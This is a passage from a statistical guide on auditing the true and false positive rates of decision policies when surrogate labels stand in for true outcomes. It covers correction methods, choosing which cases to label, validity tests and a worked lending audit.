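The judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity that summed to between 1.14 and 1.46. An ordinary 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been about 23 to 26 points wide, so even the best correction doesn't seem to have narrowed it. An auditor should always calculate the estimate from the trusted labels alone too, and drop the surrogate if it doesn't narrow the interval.

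Infairness did better with a more informative score. Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, with 872 trusted labels and 28,766 unlabelled patients. They found no significant gap in TPR or FPR between white and non-white patients. Infairness cut the variance of both gap estimates by at least 43.5% compared with using trusted labels alone, which makes the intervals about a quarter narrower.

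They also simulated an older method that recalibrates scores with a fixed type of curve. When the curve didn't fit, its 95% intervals for the TPR gap contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 trusted labels, but less than 40% with 1,000, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around a wrong value. Coverage for Infairness stayed close to 95%, but fell when the smallest group had only about 40 trusted labels, as it did for the other methods.

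### Why Rogan–Gladen becomes unstable

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. When both are 0.90, the divisor is 0.80, so an error of one point in the share with S = 1 becomes an error of 1.25 points in the corrected estimate. When both are 0.60, the divisor is 0.20 and the same error becomes 5 points. In Chen and colleagues' simulations at 0.60, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

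For the TPR there is a second danger, which a good divisor does not remove. If the error rates are the same for selected and rejected people, the divisor appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels, and so does the sensitivity. With f = 1 − specificity,

TPR = (share selected with S = 1 − f × share selected) / (share with S = 1 − f).

In group B, the corrected TPR is (0.09 − 0.26f) / (0.18 − f), where f is 1 − specificity. A specificity of 0.90 gives 80%, but 0.92 gives 69% and 0.88 gives 98%. At 0.87 the result is an impossible 112%. When few people have Y = 1, false positives make up much of the surrogate's 1s, so a small error in estimating their number changes the TPR a lot. The corrected FPR doesn't depend on the specificity, but it is vulnerable to errors in the sensitivity.

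*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommended films that were not in a catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, also judged whether each title was in the catalogue, and a person checked a sample. Only 3 of the film titles the person checked were actually missing. After a Rogan–Gladen correction, the estimated rate of invented titles was below zero for three of the four models.

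The published error rates suggest that the negative corrected rates came from the labels on titles that were in the catalogue. The judge wrongly rejected one of these 40 titles, which gives a false positive rate of 2.5%. The measured rates of invented titles were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, so subtracting 2.5 points makes the first three negative, and a single human label decided their sign. Ravikumar instead blames the three labels on invented titles. Those labels do give little information about sensitivity, since getting all three right is compatible with a true value as low as 30%. An auditor should report a corrected rate outside 0 to 100% as a failure of the correction, because replacing a negative rate with zero would hide the problem.

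### Whether the error rates carry over

The trusted cases often come from a different set of people than the audited cases, such as last year's applicants or another group. The auditor then has to assume *transport*, meaning that what the trusted set shows about the surrogate also holds for the audited cases. Lee and colleagues point out that the methods differ in what must carry over. Suppose the auditor has trusted labels only for group A, where half the people have Y = 1, and uses them to correct group B. Suppose also that the surrogate is equally accurate in both groups.

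| Method | What must be the same in both groups | Estimated share with Y = 1 in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 10% (correct) |
| PPI | Average error | 18% |
| Recalibration by surrogate | Chance that Y = 1 for each surrogate value | 24% |

Only Rogan–Gladen is still valid when the target label becomes more or less common. This is its one real advantage, and it depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same. If group B's specificity were really 0.88, using group A's 0.90 would give a TPR of 80% instead of 98%. Auditors rarely know that two groups' error rates are that close, so they need trusted labels from each group even when using Rogan–Gladen.

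The same applies to each policy in a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions, with a third model as judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 1.38 for Qwen's.

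| Correction | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −13 points | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both | −33 points | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0 points | −64 to 53 |
| PPI++, separate trusted labels | 15 points | 6 to 24 |

The shared correction indicated with high confidence that the wrong model was better, and it was worse than no correction. Even PPI++ overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends checking whether the error rates differ between the policies before sharing them, but passing this check is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference in error rates was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a 9-point lead when the models were practically equal.

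Such differences are easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Across six kinds of prompt, the scorer's F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt. The 48 checked answers per prompt were too few to rule out chance as the cause of this variation or to make a useful correction. After separate Rogan–Gladen corrections, one measured difference between prompts fell from 11 points to 3, with an interval from −15 to 20.

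### When one trusted set can serve several audits

Trusted labels are expensive, so organisations will want to reuse them. What they can reuse depends on what has changed.

When auditors adopt a new surrogate, they run it on the same trusted cases and estimate its errors again. They can reuse the trusted labels as long as the new surrogate was not trained on them.

If Y describes the person and the decision can't change it, an auditor can use one random sample of applicants with trusted labels to audit any number of policies for those applicants. For each new policy, the auditor works out whom it would select and recalculates the errors among them. Fiedler's case was different because each model wrote its own answers, so a trusted label for one model's answer couldn't be used to judge the other's.

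When the audit is applied to new applicants, PPI and recalibration need a new sample of trusted labels unless those applicants resemble the old ones. Rogan–Gladen can reuse the old error rates if a small new sample from each group shows no sign that the rates have changed. If the definition of Y changes, the old labels are useless for every method.

Audits that use the same trusted set share its sampling error. If the set happens to contain too few of the surrogate's mistakes, every audit will be off in a related way, so agreement between the audits is weaker evidence than it seems.

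### Choosing whom to label

Many organisations check a surrogate by reading cases it has labelled 1 and counting the mistakes. This doesn't count the cases it wrongly labelled 0. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how those cases can distort a comparison. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, and about 95% of the jobs it labelled remote were remote. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid more than the ones it caught. A comparison based on its labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. An auditor could find the missed jobs only by reading advertisements that the model had not labelled remote.

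For an audit of error rates, Farahat's design can be adapted as follows.

1. Divide each group into four cells by decision and surrogate value, as in the Infairness example.
2. Draw a pilot sample of 150 to 300 cases, with at least two from every cell, and have readers label them without seeing the decision or the surrogate.
3. Use the pilot to estimate p, the share of true 1s in each cell, and a provisional TPR. To measure the TPR as precisely as possible, choose the remaining cases in proportion to cell size × √(p(1 − p)) × d, where d is 1 − TPR in cells of selected people and TPR in the others.
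4. Record each person's probability of entering the sample. With two rounds of sampling it is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities in each round.
5. Weight each trusted case by 1/π, where π is that person's probability:

corrected total = sum of S over everyone + sum of (Y − S) / π over the trusted cases.

Group B's 500 labels would be spread like this.

| | People | Simple random sample | Step 3 |
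|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, S = 1 | 900 | 45 | 50 |
| Selected, S = 0 | 1,700 | 85 | 50 |
| Not selected, S = 1 | 900 | 45 | 200 |
| Not selected, S = 0 | 6,500 | 325 | 200 |

The margin of error for the true positive rate falls to about 6 points, from 9 with recalibration and a random sample. Most of the labels go to rejected people because the main uncertainty is how many people whose true label was 1 the policy rejected.

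Each trusted case in the last cell stands for 32.5 people, and the auditor can expect to find either no true 1s there or one. By the *rule of three*, if n checks find no true 1s, their share could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 1.5%, or 98 people, and the TPR could be anywhere from 74% to 82%. Farahat uses the same rule to stop the sampling formula from neglecting cells where the pilot found no errors. In his data, 28,500 advertisements had neither a flag nor any keyword suggesting remote work. He had to read 336 of them and find none remote to bring the possible share of hidden remote jobs below 0.9%.

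The recorded probabilities matter most when someone has picked cases because they are difficult. For one of Crayton's prompts, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct in a sample with many hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. Hard cases are useful for finding out what goes wrong, but they can't be used to correct a rate unless they are weighted.

The number of labels depends on the smallest gap the audit should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two groups of similar size and difficulty, each group needs about

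16 × V / gap²

trusted labels, where V is the number of labels times the squared standard error of the TPR, which the pilot supplies. In group B, V is 0.52 with the allocation in step 3, so a 10-point gap takes about 810 labels in each group and a 20-point gap about 200. With trusted labels alone, chosen at random, V is 1.6 and the 10-point gap takes about 2,500. For a 10-point difference in false positive rates, Crayton calculates that the auditor needs about 292 true 0s in each condition. More surrogate labels will not reduce any of these numbers much once there are plenty of them.

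### When no trusted label can exist

A lender can create trusted labels by approving some rejected applicants at random. An employment office can't label individual responders this way, but it can use a randomised trial to estimate the average uplift from training in each cell. If training harms nobody, that uplift equals the share of people in the cell who are responders, and the auditor can use this share in place of the trusted labels in the recalibration table. The surrogate must then use only information from before the decision, because a label that depends on the outcome would sort trained and untrained people into cells differently, making them no longer comparable.

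Expert judgments are a weaker substitute for correct labels. A correction based on them removes the surrogate's disagreements with the experts, including any where the surrogate was right, and keeps the mistakes the experts share. Crayton's reference labels came from another language model, so the corrected differences show the result of auditing with that model's labels.

With neither a trial nor experts, the auditor can still work out which error rates are possible. In group B, 12.2% of rejected people have S = 1. If the surrogate's errors are unrelated to the decision and it does better than chance, its false positive rate is at most 12.2%. Putting 0 and 12.2% into the TPR formula gives a TPR between 50% and 100%. If evidence from a similar surrogate elsewhere puts the specificity at 95% or more, the range narrows to between 50% and 59%.

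Crayton suggests an error budget for comparisons between conditions. If the measured rate in each condition could be wrong by up to 5 points in either direction, a measured difference of 7 points could really be anything from −3 to 17, while a difference of 17 points would keep its sign. The auditor can also report how large the errors would have to be to reverse the conclusion. For the 7-point difference, they would have to be just over 3.5 points in each condition, in opposite directions.

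## Testing whether a surrogate label is good enough

After correcting the error rates, an auditor still has to decide whether to rely on them. A surrogate label is good enough if its plausible error could not change the audit's finding. The same labels may be good enough to show that a policy misses more than half of all responders but far too poor to show a 4-point gap between two groups.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a surrogate label is good enough. In an earlier example, labels that were 90% accurate created a false gap of 24 points, but much less accurate labels can suffice. Suppose 60% of applicants would repay, and a surrogate assigns 1 to a random half of those who would repay and 0 to everyone else. It is only 70% accurate, but it gives the correct TPR. It would be useless for the FPR, because three in seven of the people it labels 0 would repay.

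The auditor therefore has to apply the standard to each measure separately. Across 14 datasets, Fawkes and colleagues found that label errors distort measures of how often a selection is correct more easily than they distort the true and false positive rates.

The tests below run from the strongest to the weakest.

### Outcomes that become known

The best test compares the surrogate with real outcomes that arrived later or that a lottery revealed. The auditor finalizes the surrogate labels first, then calculates each group's true positive rate twice for the same people, once with the surrogate and once with the real outcomes. The closer the gap between groups under the surrogate is to the gap under the real outcomes, the better the surrogate.

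The auditor should require that the whole confidence interval for the error in the surrogate's gap lies within the error the finding can tolerate. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test will rarely detect one. Suppose the estimated error is 2 points, with a margin of error of 6. The surrogate's gap could then be off by as much as 8 points, which is enough to erase a measured gap of 7.

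Later repayments by approved borrowers test the labels only on people the lender approved, which is why Monedo's randomly approved loans were so valuable. Applying results from approved borrowers to other people requires the transport assumption.

No later outcome will show whether a particular person is a responder, but a trial can check the total number of responders. Suppose a surrogate labels 200 of 1,000 jobseekers as responders and a trial finds an average uplift of 0.10. If training harms nobody, only 100 of the jobseekers are responders, so at least half of the 200 labels must be wrong.

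### A policy known to be random

A lottery selects people at random, so it selects those with Y = 1 and Y = 0 at the same rate. If it selects 30% of each group, every TPR and FPR should be 30%, apart from chance variation, and any other result comes from the labels or the code. The surrogate ground truth algorithm fails this test badly, as the earlier lottery example showed.

An auditor without a real lottery can stage one. For a lender, the steps are:

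1. Take approved borrowers whose repayment is known.
2. Draw lots, and treat the losers as if the lender had rejected them.
3. Hide the losers' outcomes and fill them in with the surrogate.
4. Calculate the TPR and FPR in each group.

Suppose 40% of the borrowers win and 80% of all borrowers repaid, but the surrogate predicts that only 60% of the losers repaid. The measured TPR is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.36), or 47%, instead of the correct 40%. Valdrighi and colleagues describe this distortion in their formula for imputed labels, and the auditor can see it here because the correct TPR is known.

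The test detects labels that depend on the decision, but not labels that are simply wrong. A lottery selects about the same share of any set of people, so labels made without reference to the decision will pass even if they come from coin tosses. A lottery staged among borrowers also provides no information about the people the lender really rejected.

An auditor with data from a trial can shuffle the records of who received the treatment, which removes any real effect, and then repeat the whole analysis. Zhang and Long did this in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) with SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without extra instruction files called skills. They tested a rule that withheld the skills wherever an agent already scored well without them. Before shuffling, the rule seemed to raise scores by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. After shuffling, it seemed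 to raise them by 3.5 to 6.1 points, although no real effect remained.

The rule was scored on the same runs it used to make its choices, so chance passes inflated its score. Suppose an agent passes half the time with or without the skills, and the records hold one run of each kind. A rule that picks the run without skills if it passed, and the other run if not, will appear to pass 75% of the time. When Zhang and Long scored the rule on held-out runs, they found no significant improvement.

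*CleanScore* (2026) describes a version of this check for audits that compare a model's score on a published test question with its scores on newly written versions. The auditor uses only the new versions, picks one at random to stand in for the published question, and subtracts the average score of the others from its score. The expected difference is exactly zero. For example, if three versions score 1, 0 and 1, the three possible differences are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, which sum to zero. A persistent difference therefore points to a fault in the scoring or the code. Passing the check does not prove that the published question is comparable with the new ones.

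### Other recorded outcomes

Even when no outcome directly reveals the target, several outcomes may be related to it. Guerdan and colleagues recommend *outcome cross-validation*, which means training a model to predict one recorded outcome and testing it on others that experts consider reasonable measures of the same target. In child welfare, these outcomes might be confirmed allegations, new reports, foster placements and hospital stays.

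An auditor can test a surrogate label S by comparing it with other outcomes. If S = 1 is supposed to mark children in danger, those children should later have more hospital stays for injuries than other children. Agreement with a related outcome is called *predictive validity*. The label should also have *discriminant validity*, meaning that it does not follow conceptually distinct outcomes. If S mostly follows how often a family deals with public agencies, it probably measures how closely officials watch the family.

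The auditor should make these comparisons within each group. Suppose that in one group, 12% of children with S = 1 and 4% of those with S = 0 have such a hospital stay, while in the other group the figure is 8% for both. The pooled data would still show a relationship, but in the second group the label appears to contain no information about danger. When Obermeyer and colleagues checked medical cost against chronic illness by race, it failed a similar comparison.

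A surrogate label can agree with related outcomes because they all share one bias, as re-arrest and reconviction do if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. Agreement also rarely shows how large the label's error is. Checking for agreement is therefore more useful for rejecting a surrogate than for approving one.

### Simulated data

In a simulation, the auditor knows every target label and can measure the surrogate's error exactly. A method that fails even when its own assumptions hold is not worth using, but success proves much less, because whoever writes the simulation decides how labels become wrong or missing. For example, a method that assumes outcomes are missing at random will perform well if its inventors delete outcomes at random. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design such data to highlight the problem their method addresses, which can make them overconfident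 about how it will perform in realistic settings.

A fairer simulation uses the audit's own group sizes, base rates and selection rates, and is built by someone who did not invent the method. It should violate each assumption by a plausible amount, then several at once, because Fawkes and colleagues found that such problems combine unpredictably.

Testing a surrogate against the labels in a standard research dataset is not enough, because the surrogate may be reproducing errors in those labels. Fawkes and colleagues looked for three problems in 14 such datasets: labels that measure something else, missing people or outcomes, and other decisions by the organisation that affect the outcome. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

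### Other reasonable constructions

The auditor can also build the surrogate in several defensible ways and check whether the finding changes. In the earlier lending example, the TPR gap ranged from 28 points to zero, depending on the assumed default rate among rejected applicants. If the finding changes, it depends on a choice the auditor couldn't settle from the data. A finding that stays the same could still be wrong, because the surrogates may share a mistake, especially if they use the same records. The auditor should list the alternatives in advance to avoid the temptation to dismiss those with awkward results as unreasonable.

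Close agreement can be a warning sign. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) audited a model that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. They scored its outlines for 76 patients twice, once against labels by experts and once against labels by a second model. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels.

| | Expert labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the audited model (1 = identical) | 0.897 | 0.973 |
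| Spread of scores within groups (standard deviation) | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Difference between best and worst age group | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Significant group differences | 0 of 63 tests | 11 of 63 tests |

The machine labels made the age gap smaller but statistically significant, because the two models agreed so closely that little random variation was left. An auditor who looked only at significance would have reported a new disparity. Juni and colleagues advise reporting a gap's size as well as its significance, and distrusting labels that agree with the audited model much more than experts do.

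### When the checking model has learned the mistake

Some checks can flag label errors without any trusted labels. A common one is to train a model on the labels, use it to predict cases it was not trained on, and flag those where a confident prediction differs from the label. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested this on outlines in 30,000 face photographs, after deliberately shrinking some of the women's outlines.

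The check worked when half of the women's outlines were shrunken. The suspected error rate for women rose to 15.0%, from 3.1% with no shrunken outlines, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. The check also showed that the outlines were too small, with a net shortfall of 6.1% of the outlined area. But when all the women's outlines were too small, the estimated shortfall fell to 2.9%, because the checking model had learned to draw women's outlines too small and no longer detected much of the error in the labels.

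The measured gap in performance was no more reliable. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured with the faulty labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. An auditor would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer. The check gave a much clearer signal, even in the worst case, when Parikh and colleagues ran it against correct labels.

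This check is therefore least reliable when the labels for a whole group are wrong in the same way, so a low rate of suspected errors can't justify a small allowance for error in the audit.

### How much error would change the finding

A *tipping-point analysis* calculates how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose an audit measures a TPR of 75% in one group and 69% in another. In both groups, 30% of people have Y = 1 and the policy's true FPR is 20%. The auditor believes the surrogate has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that its errors are unrelated to the decision.

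1. The PPV is 0.90 × 0.30 / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.305, or 88.5%.
2. Since measured TPR = PPV × TPR + (1 − PPV) × FPR, the true TPRs are 82% and 75%, a gap of 6.8 points.
3. If the second group's true TPR were also 82%, the surrogate would measure it as 69% only with a PPV of (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.82 − 0.20), or 79%.
4. That PPV requires false positives to make up 7.2% of the group. Since 70% of the group has Y = 0, this is about one in ten of them, a specificity of 90%.

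A fall in specificity from 95% to about 90% in the second group alone would therefore produce the whole gap, though other changes could too.

| What differs from the auditor's belief | Value at which the gap disappears |
|---|---|
| Specificity in the second group | 90% instead of 95% |
| Specificity in both groups | 97.5% in the first and 92.5% in the second |
| Sensitivity in the second group | 44% instead of 90% |
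| Share of the second group with Y = 1 | 17% instead of 30% |

Sensitivity hardly matters here, so the auditor should use the budget for trusted labels to measure specificity. With 100 checked cases of Y = 0 in each group, uncertainty about specificity alone gives the 6.8-point gap a margin of error of about 8 points. With 300 in each group, the margin is just under 5 points, which rules out a gap of zero if the other figures are right.

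Fewer wrong labels can erase the gap between the groups if the errors may depend on the decision. Out of 1,000 people in the second group, about 305 have S = 1, and the policy selected 210 of them. If 25 of the 95 it rejected really have Y = 0, the group's TPR is 210 / 280, or 75%, the same as the first group's measured rate. Those 25 errors are 2.5% of the group's labels.

Such worst cases may be unrealistic, so the auditor can exclude patterns nobody would expect. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any COMPAS score level were hidden. Under that assumption, it took 30 hidden reoffenders instead of 20 to overturn the claim that scores meant the same for both races, which is still very few, so the claim remains fragile.

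### An acceptance rule set in advance

An auditor who sees the results first can always find a reason to trust convenient labels. Before calculating any error rate, the auditor should therefore write down:

1. the finding to test, including the smallest gap that matters
2. the largest plausible label error in each group and under each decision, with the evidence for it
3. the tests the surrogate has to pass, and the pass mark for each
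4. the other constructions to try.

The auditor then recalculates the finding across the whole range of plausible errors, including sampling error, and reaches one of three verdicts.

- **Usable.** The surrogate passes its tests and the finding is the same across the whole range. The auditor reports a corrected estimate with its interval.
- **Usable only as bounds.** The auditor can defend a limit on the errors, but the finding changes somewhere within it. The auditor reports the range and no single figure.
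- **Not usable.** Nobody can defend a limit, the range is no narrower than it would be without the surrogate, or the surrogate fails a test and the auditor can't repair it.

For imputed labels, Valdrighi and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for judging a policy fair. Two groups' rates of correct decisions are guaranteed to differ by at most 10 points if the measured gap and the part of it that imputation could have created are each at most 5 points. The limits are stricter for TPR gaps, and each falls to 4 points if imputation may have lowered a group's measured TPR by as much as a fifth. A policy that doesn't meet this condition isn't necessarily unfair.

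### What the audit report must disclose

Readers can't judge a surrogate from the error rates alone. The report should state:

- the target label, and why the auditor chose it
- how many people in each group have recorded, imputed, expert or machine labels, and how many cases the auditor dropped
- how the auditor made the surrogate, including model versions, training data and any use of the audited policy's scores or decisions
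- where the trusted labels came from, and the surrogate's error rates for each group and decision
- the acceptance rule and the date the auditor fixed it
- every test and alternative construction, including the failures
- measured and corrected rates, with the size of each gap and its interval
- the tipping point
- the verdict, and when it expires.

A verdict needs an expiry date because, as Solozobov found, monitoring can miss a change in how features relate to outcomes.

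### One case from start to finish

A regulator asks whether a lender turns away creditworthy applicants from group B more often than those from group A. The auditor tests whether the share of creditworthy applicants the lender approves (the true positive rate, or TPR) is at least 5 percentage points lower in group B. For rejected applicants, the surrogate is a repayment rate predicted from how people with similar files repaid other lenders. Based on an earlier comparison, the auditor assumes each group's predicted rate could be up to 10 percentage points too high or too low.

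| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Approved and repaid | 6,300 | 5,100 |
| Rejected | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Predicted repayment rate among the rejected | 60% | 50% |
| Measured TPR | 78% | 72% |

In a staged lottery that keeps 60% of borrowers, the measured true positive rates are 60% and 61%, within the 2-point pass mark. In both groups, rejected applicants with more favorable predictions later had fewer court judgments for debt. But two other ways of constructing the surrogate label give gaps of 4 and 8 points between the groups, one below the 5-point threshold and one above it.

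The measured gap is 6 points, but with the 10-point errors, the true gap could be from −1 to 13 points. It would be below 5 if fewer than 48% of group B's rejected applicants would have repaid, which is only 2 points less than predicted. Without a surrogate, the range would be −32 to 44 points, so the labels are informative, but the verdict is "usable only as bounds".

The regulator wants a firmer answer, so the lender agrees to lend to 150 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group. Of these, 88 repay in group A and 87 in group B. The surrogate's estimate of the repayment rate was about right for group A but 8 percentage points too low for group B. The staged lottery did not reveal this error because it involved only approved borrowers.

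With the new repayment rates of 59% and 58%, the TPRs are 78% and 69%. The gap is 9.4 points, and its entire interval, from 5.7 to 13.1, is above the threshold. The corrected labels are now usable. The auditor reports that the lender misses a larger share of creditworthy applicants in group B, and that the gap is wider than the original labels showed.
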